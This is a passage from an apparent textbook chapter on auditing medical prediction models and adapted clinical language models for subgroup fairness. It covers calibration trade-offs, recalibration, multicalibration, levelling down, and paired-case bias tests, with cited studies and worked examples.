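As in the blood-test example, error rates can differ between groups even when the predicted risks are correct in every group. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, which uses Jordanian health records, reports acceptable calibration in both sexes. But at one shared threshold, sensitivity was 0.76 in women and 0.90 in men, and specificity was 0.80 in women and 0.49 in men.

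Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when prevalence differs. Take a group in which a share π is ill. Let y be the average predicted risk of its ill members and x that of its healthy members. Calibration requires the average prediction in the whole group to equal π:

π × y + (1 − π) × x = π

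Rearranging gives

x = (1 − y) × π / (1 − π)

If two groups have different prevalences, the factor π / (1 − π) differs between them, so x and y can both be the same in the two groups only if 1 − y is zero. Then y is 1 and x is 0, which means that the model predicts every outcome perfectly. For example, if prevalence is 20% in one group and 50% in the other, and ill people average a predicted risk of 60% in both, healthy people would average 10% in the first group and 40% in the second. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that meeting all the fairness conditions even approximately requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction.

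Their theorem concerns average predicted risks. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a version for yes-or-no flags, prompted by a dispute over a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It is the earlier formula for positive predictive value, rearranged:

1 − specificity = π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

where PPV is positive predictive value. If a flag is right half the time in both groups and sensitivity is 80% in both, then 9% of healthy people get a false alarm where prevalence is 10%, and 34% where it is 30%.

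Despite these results, a calibrated model can sometimes have equal error rates across groups at one particular threshold, t, because calibration does not require equal positive predictive values. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) gives the condition for this. In each group, the share of flagged people who are ill must be at least t, and the share of unflagged people who are ill must be below t.

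The earlier example with prevalences of 20% and 5% meets this condition. The error rates were equal, and flags were right 67% of the time in group A and 30% in group B. Among unflagged people, 5% are ill in A and 1% in B. If each person's score is the percentage for their group and flag status, the score is calibrated in both groups, and any threshold between about 6% and 29% flags the same people with equal error rates. At a threshold of 40%, no one in group B would be flagged, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

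That score has only two values per group, so it discards any finer information about who is at greater risk, which can be a serious loss. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that equalizing error rates generally means giving up the most accurate decisions. They also show that better data widen the range of thresholds at which both criteria can hold.

### Choosing what the audit requires

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* notes that fairness has no single accepted criterion. It describes calibration as important in medicine because calibration covers the whole range of risk, and it considers error rates relevant where care follows an accepted threshold.

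When a model's threshold is based on the consequences of each type of error, it is better to require calibration near that threshold in every subgroup than to require equal error rates. Patients with the same predicted risk near the threshold then have the same real risk, whichever group they belong to. Using separate thresholds to equalise the error rates would treat patients with the same risk differently depending on their group. In the Jordanian example, raising the men's specificity to the women's level would leave some men untreated even though their risk is higher than that of some women who receive treatment.

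Even if every predicted risk is correct, sensitivity can be much lower in one group, whose ill members are then more likely to be missed. Those patients care about being diagnosed, and good average calibration in their group does not help them. This is a reason to report error rates as well as calibration. It may also justify a lower threshold for that group if clinicians and patients agree that a missed case does more harm there, for instance because its members are less likely to be diagnosed later.

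Neither criterion protects against undertesting, because a model calibrated to the recorded diagnoses will reproduce it.

The conflict between the criteria does not justify a drop in one group's sensitivity after adaptation, because the before-and-after comparison uses the same patients, so prevalence is the same. If the drop comes from a deliberate change in threshold, the reduction in false alarms should outweigh the additional missed cases, using the agreed weight for each error. The malnutrition model would fail that test in any hospital that considers a missed case at least twice as bad as a needless visit.

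## Finding the cause of a subgroup gap and choosing a remedy

When an audit finds that a model's predicted risks are wrong for one group or site, researchers can recalibrate the model there. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue that they should first find out why the risks are wrong, because the same correction can help or harm patients depending on the cause.

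### Recalibration as a reflex

Their main example is a model built at hospital A to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. Researchers at hospital B find that it is poorly calibrated there and recalibrate it. The mismatch arises because pathologists at the two hospitals assess tumours differently, so which version is better depends on how pathologists assess them elsewhere and how they will do so in the future.

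| How pathologists work | Better model |
|---|---|
| Hospital A is typical and B is an outlier | The original, in most places |
| Hospital B is typical and A is an outlier | The recalibrated one, in most places |
| Both approaches are common | Whichever matches the hospital's own approach |
| There are three common approaches | One of three versions, matched to the approach |
| Hospital A is typical and B is about to switch to its approach | The original, even at hospital B |

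The calibration results at hospital B could be identical in all five cases, so someone has to ask the pathologists to tell the cases apart. The last row matters most to a hospital updating a model for its own use, because recalibration would harm its future patients. The first row is a weaker argument against local updating, because the recalibrated model would suit hospital B as long as its pathologists kept their habits, though it would do harm if other hospitals adopted it.

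Swaminathan and colleagues also collected real cases. In one, a prostate cancer model gave family history too little weight for patients in ordinary care. Its developers had used data from a screening trial that recorded family history for everyone, whereas clinical records tend to mention only the more serious cases. Any hospital can use that explanation without collecting new data. Two dementia models remained inaccurate even after researchers refitted the intercept, because their developers had used data from younger people, in whom weight and cholesterol relate differently to dementia.

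The cause matters just as much when the error affects a subgroup. Suppose 20% of a group are ill and the model predicts 20% on average, but doctors test the group so rarely that they diagnose only 14% of its members. The model will seem to overestimate risk. Recalibrating it to match the diagnoses would lower the group's predicted risks, so fewer people would reach the threshold for further tests, and the undertesting would get worse.

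Swaminathan and colleagues doubt that correcting models site by site is workable, partly because nobody has defined what counts as local. They point out that patients in London probably differ more from patients in North East England than from patients in Paris. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, often with fewer than five beds, so separate studies of a sepsis model at each one would be too slow and expensive.

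### The case for updating locally

Many statisticians recommend considering an update as soon as a model proves poorly calibrated, as Van Calster and colleagues did in a 2019 paper. A search for causes may take months or find nothing, and patients receive inaccurate risk estimates in the meantime.

Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, provide evidence for this view. They rebuilt a model that predicts five-year survival with COPD, using data from 55,593 patients in England diagnosed between 2004 and September 2012. They then tested it on patients diagnosed from then until the end of 2014. For each of the two regional tests, they left that region's patients out of the training data.

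| Later patients | Number | Predicted survival | Actual survival | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 10,907 | 76% | 79% | 0.79 |
| London | 1,492 | 75% | 81% | 0.80 |
| North East | 235 | 75% | 75% | 0.79 |

Refitting only the intercept removed nearly all of the average error in these three settings, but the researchers measured the improvement on the same patients they had used for the correction, with a statistical adjustment for overfitting. A better test used patients diagnosed from 2010 to September 2012 for the update and later patients to evaluate it. The error in predicted survival fell from 3.0 percentage points to between 0.8 and 0.9. Elayan and colleagues caution that chance could account for some of this.

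The model needed correction in London but apparently not in the North East, which supports checking locally and suggests that a single update for all of England would be arbitrary. The good match in the North East may be luck, since the interval around it allows an error of about five points in either direction. Recalibrating there did no visible harm, but building a new model from the region's 235 patients did. The new model had an AUROC of 0.73, and its calibration slope of 0.29 means its predictions were far too extreme.

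The two positions are closer than they appear. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has investigated the cause, and they consider even a partial explanation useful. In the lung disease study, the outcome was death, taken from national records, so a change in labelling probably doesn't explain the gap, and updating the model is fairly easy to defend. An update is much harder to defend when the outcome is a diagnosis that doctors may make more often in one group than in another.

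### Hospitals with too few patients

Even a hospital that wants to update its model may not have enough patients to do so. In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) studied a readmission model in use at a large urban hospital in Tennessee and two hospitals in mainly rural areas. They compared the number of patients that statistical guidelines require for recalibration with the average number available each year.

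| Hospital | Patients required | Patients available |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | 14,244 | 42,303 |
| First rural | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Second rural | 15,299 | 905 |

The second rural hospital would need almost ten years to collect the required number of predictions at its 2024 rate of 1,584 a year, and many more years for a subgroup. When the rural hospitals recalibrated with the patients they had, calibration improved on average but varied more from year to year. Pooling all three hospitals' data provided enough cases but barely changed the result, because the urban hospital supplied 88% to 97% of them. Duplicating patients until the total met the requirement adds no new information, and it worked at the first rural hospital but failed at the second.

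Brown and colleagues also simulated hospital networks with intensive care data and tried filling the shortage of patients with artificial records. They conclude that records generated by neural networks worked best, but this is mainly true compared with other ways of enlarging the data. In their main simulation, local or pooled data without artificial records gave better calibration than any type of artificial record in three of the four groups of smaller hospitals with too few patients.

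A small hospital can still make a small correction, such as refitting only the intercept, or borrow one from a larger hospital whose errors have the same cause. Two hospitals that send samples to the same pathology laboratory may need the same correction even if they are far apart. Swaminathan and colleagues' approach is most useful here, because an explanation found at one hospital can apply to others that could never run their own study.

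### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Likely cause of the gap | Remedy to consider first | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation made the model worse for the group | The original model for that group, or another adapted one | Staff must know who belongs to the group |
| Prevalence differs between groups | Separate recalibration | Enough reliable labels in every group |
| Few training cases came from the group | Reweighting, or more local data | Worse results for other groups, or slow collection |
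| The model relies on a misleading clue | Retraining, or a correction for the clue | Scores may stop matching real risks |
| Doctors test or label the group differently | New labels or wider testing | Expert time |
| The inputs reveal less about the group's risk | A better test or more inputs | Money, and more procedures for patients |

The first remedy in the table often requires the fewest resources. In the earlier before-and-after example, a hospital that used the adapted model for group A and the original for group B would catch 412 of the 500 ill patients, compared with 404 if it used the adapted model for everyone. The gap between the groups would shrink from 11 points to 3.

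Separate recalibration fits an intercept and slope for each group. The malnutrition model appears to have been recalibrated this way for women and men. Separate thresholds need less data because they do not change the predicted risks, but if those risks are already correct, patients with the same risk will be treated differently depending on their group.

### Reweighting and worst-group training

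Reweighting makes each case from a small group count more during training. Worst-group training instead concentrates on whichever group currently has the largest loss. The earlier fine-tuning example illustrates both methods. It had one adjustable number, whose best value was 10 for group A and 20 for group B.

| Method | Chosen value | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 14 | 16 | 36 |
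| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11 | 1 | 81 |
| Equal weight for each group | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| A separate value for each group | 10 and 20 | 0 | 0 |

Worst-group training would also give 15 here, but the two methods give different answers when one group is harder to predict. If unavoidable uncertainty added 30 to group B's loss, equal weights would still give 15, while worst-group training would give 16.5. Moving from 15 to 16.5 would lower group B's loss from 55 to 42 and raise group A's from 25 to 42.

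*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method at two Boston hospitals. The models predicted which emergency patients doctors would admit, using 160,016 adult visits at one hospital and 22,222 visits at a children's hospital. The method searches for a model with good overall balanced accuracy whose highest miss rate in any group is low. For groups defined by both ethnicity and gender, it cut the average miss rate from 14.2% to 12.5% among adults and from 10.8% to 10.2% among children. AUROC changed by no more than 0.01, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.67 to 0.64 in the children's data.

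### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated in every group on a long list, including groups that overlap. The paper's procedure finds a group whose predictions are biased, corrects those predictions, and repeats until no group on the list has an error above a chosen limit.

Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for everyone, the four combinations of age and sex are equally common, and the list contains women, men, older people and younger people.

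| | Older women | Older men | Younger women | Younger men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Original prediction | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After adding 10 points for women | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| After adding 5 points for older people | 35% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| After subtracting 5 points for younger people | 35% | 25% | 25% | 15% |

The procedure now stops because the average prediction is right for all four groups on the list. Yet the predictions for all four combinations are wrong by five points, though three of them were right at the start. Adding the combinations to the list fixes this. The full version of multicalibration also checks each band of predicted risk separately, so that errors at high and low risks cannot cancel out. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) explains that the software has to save the corrections and apply them in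 the same order to each new patient.

In real data, Lett and colleagues found the same advantage to correcting combinations of attributes. Across groups defined by both ethnicity and gender, the average expected calibration error among adults was 0.083 without correction, 0.074 when they corrected each attribute separately and 0.065 when they corrected the combinations. Among children, the figures were 0.111, 0.086 and 0.080.

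Very small groups gain less. Lett and colleagues skipped any combination of group and risk band with less than 0.1% of the sample. American Indian and Alaska Native patients accounted for 427 of the 160,016 adult visits. Setting aside half of the visits for testing and dividing the rest by gender left only about 100 of these patients' visits per gender, and a single risk band needed 80 to qualify. The procedure therefore probably made few corrections specific to these patients.

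The labels may also reflect unfair admission decisions. The hospital admitted 39% of White adults and 14% of Black adults, and a model calibrated to those decisions will repeat any unfairness in them.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) say in *MCGrad* that few companies use multicalibration because they must list the groups by hand, the methods are hard to scale, and using them may worsen other performance measures. Their own method, developed largely at Meta, finds the groups automatically.

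### Whether the correction carries over to new populations

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, proved that a multicalibrated model can estimate the average outcome accurately in populations that its developers never saw. Let w(x) be how many times more common patients with inputs x are in the target than in the source, and let p(x) be the model's prediction. Then

average outcome in the target = source average of w(x) × y

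average prediction in the target = source average of w(x) × p(x)

Subtracting one from the other gives

error in the target average = source average of w(x) × (y − p(x))

Kim and colleagues use a form of multicalibration that keeps the last quantity small for every weighting function on a list. If the list includes w, or something close to it, the estimate of the target average is nearly right. The method works without target labels, and developers don't have to know the target population when they build the model. The usual alternative is to estimate w again for each new population.

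In the age and sex example, suppose 70% of the patients at a new hospital are older women and 10% belong to each of the other combinations. The true average risk is 34%, but the original model predicts 20%. The model corrected for the four broad groups predicts 31%, and the one corrected for the combinations predicts 34%. Correcting for age and sex separately is not enough because the new hospital has more older women in particular. *HappyMap* (2023) states more generally that the guarantee holds when the list includes the weighting that turns the source into the target.

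The proof also assumes that patients with the same inputs have the same risk in both places. If older women at the new hospital had a 50% risk, the true average would be 41%, but the model would still predict 34%, and the unlabelled data would not reveal the error. Under the same assumption, *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that calibration within groups can carry over to some extent, in addition to the average.

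The assumption can easily fail. *Beyond reweighting* examined four hypotheses, each tested on 13 panels of participants, and found that differences in the participants' measured characteristics were not enough to explain why the results varied. The study was not about medicine, but hospitals also differ in ways their records do not capture. Multicalibration is a sensible precaution before a model moves to a new site, but checking the model there still requires labels from that site.

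### Adding data from other hospitals

More data seems the natural remedy when a group has few training cases. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this remedy in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using intensive care records from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,000 of its patients, added 1,000 from another hospital, and measured the change in accuracy on 400 of the first hospital's patients.

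At one hospital, adding data from any other source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". These patients made up 5% of that hospital's patients, so a test set of 400 would include about 21 of them, and one patient's result would change the group's accuracy by nearly five points. Tan and colleagues tried choosing the source with the most patients from the group, the highest share of them, or the most similar ones, but none of these rules reliably predicted which data would help.

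A better guide was whether the added data narrowed the difference between the share of the group that the model flagged and the share that had the outcome. This difference is partly tied to the model's error rate by arithmetic, because the error rate can never be smaller than the difference. Measuring it also requires labels for the group at the target hospital.

Tan and colleagues then recalibrated the models on 200 held-out patients. The table gives the average change in accuracy for the best and worst choices of added data.

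| Change in percentage points | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best source | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best source, recalibrated | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Worst source | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst source, recalibrated | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

The paper concludes that adding data and recalibrating together improves the worst outcomes, but its figures support this only for White patients. The 200 patients came from the same mix as the training data, so few belonged to the smaller groups, and a single recalibration would mostly have fitted the majority. Labelled data from patients in the group at the target hospital is safer than a large dataset from elsewhere, although more data from the same hospital also lowered accuracy for some groups.

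### Synthetic images

Another way to get more cases is to generate them. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on real medical images, used them to produce extra images of particular diseases and groups, and added these to the training data of diagnostic models (*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*).

For chest X-rays, the researchers trained on 201,055 images from one collection and tested on 17,723 from another. Average AUROC on the second collection rose by a relative 5.2%, and the gap between the sexes shrank by 45%. For skin conditions, they limited the training data to at most 100 images from patients of the less common sex. Synthetic images raised sensitivity for three high-risk conditions by a relative 27% among American patients and 64% among Australian patients. The generator had been trained on unlabelled Australian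 images, so the Australian result might not hold for a population absent from the generator's training data.

Simpler methods may provide part of the benefit of synthetic images. In lymph-node images from a new hospital, combining synthetic images with random colour changes improved accuracy by 48.5% over the basic model, but by only 3.2% over a model trained with the colour changes alone. Ktena and colleagues warn that a generator may produce wrong or repetitive images for rare combinations of disease and group, and that a classifier trained on them could make confident mistakes. They recommend synthetic images only as a supplement to real data collection.

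Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, report larger reductions. They generated about 84,000 chest X-rays, 6,000 for each diagnostic label. As the synthetic share of the training data grew from 0% to 100%, one model's AUROC rose from 0.911 to 0.932. The gap between the sexes fell from 0.030 to 0.003 and the racial gap from 0.062 to 0.010.

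It is unclear which test images produced these figures. The same model's AUROC reached 0.902 on synthetic images but never exceeded 0.858 on the study's three real collections. If the group results come partly from synthetic patients, they are weak evidence about real ones. The evidence on overall performance is clearer, because adding synthetic images to the real training data raised this model's AUROC on all three real collections, by 0.008 to 0.066.

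### Correcting for a misleading clue

A model may perform badly for a group because it relies on a clue that the group lacks, as the collapsed-lung model did with chest drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) treats this as a calibration problem. If most patients with a drain in the training data are ill, a well-calibrated model should give those patients higher risks. But it can then misjudge untreated patients who are ill, or treated patients who have recovered.

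Their remedy adjusts both groups' scores to the same prevalence. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the common prevalence) / (odds of disease in the patient's group)

Suppose 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one are ill, and the common prevalence is 50%. The formula divides the odds by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplies them by 3 for the others. A score of 60% for a patient with a drain falls to 33%, and a score of 40% for a patient without one rises to 67%, so the two patients' order reverses.

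Kina and Petersen trained models on 2,307 chest X-rays in which drains and disease usually occurred together. They measured AUROC on two test sets. In the matching set, ill patients had drains and healthy patients did not. The reversed set had the opposite pattern.

| Model | Matching set, before | Matching set, after | Reversed set, before | Reversed set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
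| MedSigLIP, a pretrained model | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

The network had evidently learned real signs of disease, and the correction recovered them without retraining. But there were only 100 test images, so the margin of error on each figure is at least 0.1. Both sets also compare only patients with a drain to patients without one, so they don't show how well the model finds disease among untreated patients.

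The corrected scores no longer match real risks wherever prevalence truly differs between the groups. That may be acceptable when the groups are patients with and without a chest drain, because the drain is a result of treatment. If a disease is more common in one ethnic group, the same correction would understate that group's risk. The hospital also has to know whether each new patient has a drain, because each group has its own correction.

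### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% in group A and 80% in group B. If staff ignored one in nine of its correct flags in group A, sensitivity would be 80% in both groups, but ten more of every 100 ill people in group A would go undiagnosed and nobody in group B would benefit. Philosophers call this levelling down. Lett and colleagues chose to reduce the highest miss rate partly because a method that only equalises miss rates can close the gap by levelling down.

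Training can have the same effect less visibly. In the one-number example, ordinary fine-tuning gave a loss of 1 for group A and 81 for group B, and equal weighting removed the gap by moving both to 25. Group B gained while group A lost, so this is a trade-off rather than pure levelling down. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does and on whether a separate model for each group could avoid it.

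A group's score can fall without any loss to patients. When the score of Kina and Petersen's network dropped from 0.995 to 0.73, the network lost an advantage that came from recognising drains. Their correction normally preserves the ranking among patients with a drain and among patients without one, so the ranking within each group is no less accurate.

The auditor can check for levelling down by comparing each group's results under the remedy with the best result any available model achieves for that group. If one group loses and no other gains, the hospital should reject the remedy, no matter how small the remaining gap is.

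### Using race or sex as an input

Many of these remedies can be used only if the patient's group is available to the model or the staff. Recalibrating separately by race uses race as an input even if the original model did not. Swaminathan and colleagues add that changing the intercept for a different ethnic population amounts to adding a coefficient for race, which researchers generally discourage without a strong causal reason.

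The medical argument for including an attribute is that leaving it out can make risk estimates wrong. The diabetes model without ethnicity lost more than half of the benefit to Asian patients. Sex can also affect how a disease develops or appears. The argument against including race is that it often stands in for factors such as poverty, access to care or exposure to discrimination. Lett and colleagues treat race, ethnicity and gender as imperfect proxies for such barriers. If a racial group is undertested, a race coefficient learned from its data would lower the group's predicted risk and make the undertesting look justified.

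If the auditor can identify the real cause, it is usually better to use that as the input than race. If a model does worse on one ethnic group because its members mostly attend a clinic with an old scanner, correcting for the scanner would help everyone scanned there and would not change the predicted risks of members scanned elsewhere. If the cause remains unknown, the choice is harder, because leaving race out may keep a known error in place and including it may preserve an injustice.

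The law differs between countries. European Union data protection law allows data on racial or ethnic origin to be processed only under listed conditions. In the United States, a 2024 federal rule on discrimination in health care required providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital needs current legal advice on whether it may hold the attribute to audit the model and, separately, whether it may let it affect a patient's predicted risk or treatment.

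### Keeping the old model or using none

If no remedy helps the harmed group without serious damage elsewhere, the hospital can keep the unadapted model. This gives up the improvement for everyone else, and is sound only if the old model is safe at the new site. The hospital can also limit the adapted model to the groups it works for and have clinicians assess other patients without it. Those patients then get no benefit from the model, so the hospital should keep collecting labelled cases from them.

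It makes sense not to use any model when even the best version does worse for a group than the care those patients would otherwise receive, or when the labels are too poor to tell. For example, a model with a sensitivity of 72% in one group may help those patients if doctors working alone would catch 60% of cases, but would harm them if doctors now catch 80% and would miss more by trusting the model.

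## Auditing adapted language models and systems outside medicine

Hospitals also adapt language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The source domain is mostly general text, and the target domain is clinical writing. An adapted model may sort patients by urgency, answer a doctor's question or draft advice. Auditors still compare the model before and after adaptation, group by group, but much of what it writes has no single correct answer to check against.

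### What adaptation changes in a language model

Developers usually adapt a general-purpose base model through continued pretraining, instruction tuning or both. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next word, as in its original training, but on medical articles, guidelines or clinical notes. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it learns to respond in the expected form.

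*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) found that clinical models picked up the style of medical text faster than its facts during continued pretraining. A model may therefore sound like a clinician before it has learned much more medicine, and doctors who judge it by its prose will overrate it.

### Comparing a model with its own base

To find out what adaptation did, an auditor has to compare the adapted model with the exact model it came from, since another developer's model may also differ in size, age and training data. The auditor should also tune the prompt (the instructions and examples that come with each question) separately for each model, because small changes in wording can alter the answers.

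In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) did this for ten medical language models and two that also read images. For each model, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions. They counted a medical model as better or worse than its base model only if the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero. The table shows the language models' results as shares of all model and data set pairings.

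| Type of question | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three worked examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, three worked examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, both models fine-tuned on the task | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, both models fine-tuned on the task | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

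The fourth row is the only clear success, with an average gain of just 1.6 percentage points. When Jeong and colleagues tuned the prompt only for the medical model and dropped the statistical test, the figure in the first row rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. Apart from the worked examples, the best prompts for the two models in one pair differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

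### Newer medical models do better

Those models are now old, and more recent ones look better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models by their average win rate over 19 benchmarks with checkable answers. Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, while its base model, Gemma 3, scored 0.461. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested the small versions of both models on the same 1,273 exam questions. MedGemma's accuracy was 6.8 points higher, well beyond what chance would explain.

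This probably overturns the older result for exam questions, at least for the MedGemma family. But neither study tuned the prompt separately for each model, so part of the gain could come from a prompt that happened to suit MedGemma.

The advantage also depends on the task. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to draw conclusions from groups of medical studies. Automated judges preferred MedGemma's answers when the models worked from memory, but the difference was no longer significant once both models had source documents. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medically tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B handled medical jargon worse than its general counterpart. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a newer general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average score. A hospital should therefore test a current general model alongside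 the adapted model and its base.

### The paired-case test

An auditor can test whether a patient's stated race, sex, language or income affects a model's answers by giving the model copies of a written case that differ only in that attribute and comparing the results. If the attribute has no bearing on the clinical question, the answer should stay the same. This avoids comparing groups of real patients, who differ in many ways at once, and the auditor doesn't need a verified diagnosis to detect a change. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that the test can show that the attribute changed the answer, but not why.

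Auditors need to run the same test on the base model, because general models' answers already vary with details such as gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites emergency triage audits in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers in five commercial models. A rate of 15% after adaptation could therefore be better or worse than the base model's rate.

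Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, wrote 12 versions of each emergency case, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. They compared the sexes with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size, and the racial groups with a Friedman test, which handles more than two versions. On a scale where 1 is most urgent and 5 least, GPT-4o mini gave men an average of 2.76 and women 2.65. White men averaged 3.05 and Native Hawaiian women 2.38, so an auditor who compared only the sexes would have missed most of the difference. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model for triage, but tested only general models for bias.

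### A triage model before and after fine-tuning

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a model before and after adaptation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 117,000 short case descriptions labelled with the urgency levels nurses had assigned. They then added one phrase at a time to 352 children's emergency records and checked whether the phrase changed the urgency level the model assigned. In the prompt, they instructed both the original and fine-tuned models to ignore non-clinical information.

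Before testing for bias, they ran each case five times to see how much the answers varied when the input stayed the same. One version of MedGemma 4B gave the same answer all five times in only 3.7% of cases, so they excluded it. Both Qwen models gave the same answer all five times in every case.

Across all the phrases, the base model changed its answer 16.0% of the time and the fine-tuned model 5.3%. The table separates the changes by direction because rating a sick child as less urgent is usually the more dangerous mistake.

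| Phrase added | Base: less urgent | Base: more urgent | Fine-tuned: less urgent | Fine-tuned: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Arrived in a night or weekend surge | 7.1% | 8.2% | 10.5% | 2.8% |

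Adding any phrase changes the answers, so the best measure of bias is the difference between the effects of two phrases. In the base model, adding "speaks English" produced a net shift of 9.4 percentage points towards less urgent levels, and adding "needs an interpreter" produced a net shift of 8.2 points towards more urgent ones. Fine-tuning reduced this language gap from 17.6 points to 0.9. It reduced the insurance gap less, from 7.7 points to 4.5, and insured children were still more likely to move to a less urgent level.

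In the last row, the total share of changed answers fell slightly, but the number of cases moved to a less urgent level, which is the dangerous direction, rose from 25 to 37. This increase could be due to chance, but the overall rate of 5.3% does not show it.

Aljohani and colleagues also added findings that should make a case more urgent, because a model that gave every patient the same answer would pass any paired-case test. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the base model raised the urgency in 86% of cases and the fine-tuned model in all of them. For severe pain, the figures were 64% and 90%. Fine-tuning had made the model more sensitive to relevant details as well as less sensitive to irrelevant ones.

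The result is limited because both models used the same prompt and nurses' own biases may have shaped the training labels. A repeat on 245 cases in the style of a triage handbook gave similar results, but the training data also included 245 handbook-style cases, so the fine-tuned model may have seen the test cases during training. General medical training didn't prevent changed answers either. A 27-billion-parameter MedGemma changed 41% of its answers, although the study didn't test the base model it was built from.

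### When fine-tuning moves the gap

Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz got a more mixed result in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,409 examples, balanced by gender and ethnicity, built from difficult cases published in a medical journal. The table shows accuracy relative to the same cases with no ethnicity stated.

| Stated ethnicity | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
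|---|---|---|
| Arab | −1.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Asian | −3.5 points | +2.5 points |
| Black | +2.5 points | −2.4 points |
| Hispanic | −1.5 points | +2.5 points |
| White | −3.5 points | +1.5 points |

The accuracy gap between women and men narrowed from 1.6 points to 1.0, but the gap between the best and worst ethnic groups grew from about six points to about eight. Cases with Black patients went from the highest accuracy to the lowest. Balanced training data did not guarantee similar accuracy across groups, though without confidence intervals it is hard to know how much of these changes is due to chance.

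Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) looked for stereotypes more directly in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*. They removed all signs of gender from 958 French social histories and asked nine models to guess each patient's gender from details such as occupation and smoking, with "uncertain" as an option. Three medically adapted models leaned the same way as the general ones, slightly more strongly. This is weak evidence about adaptation because two of the three came from Llama 3 but were compared with the later Llama 3.3, and because the team chose the prompt by testing it on general models.

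### Checking stated confidence by group

Auditors can measure a language model's confidence by prompting it for a confidence rating, or by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers vary in meaning. They then compare average confidence with the share of correct answers in each group, much as they would for predicted risks. Paired cases are useful because both versions of a question have the same correct answer and the same difficulty.

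In this invented example, each exam question has one version about a patient from group A and one about a patient from group B.

| | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, group A | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Base model, group B | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Adapted model, group A | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| Adapted model, group B | 90% | 76% | 14 points |

Adaptation raised accuracy in both groups. But if doctors double-check only answers with confidence below 85%, they will now miss far more mistakes, especially in group B.

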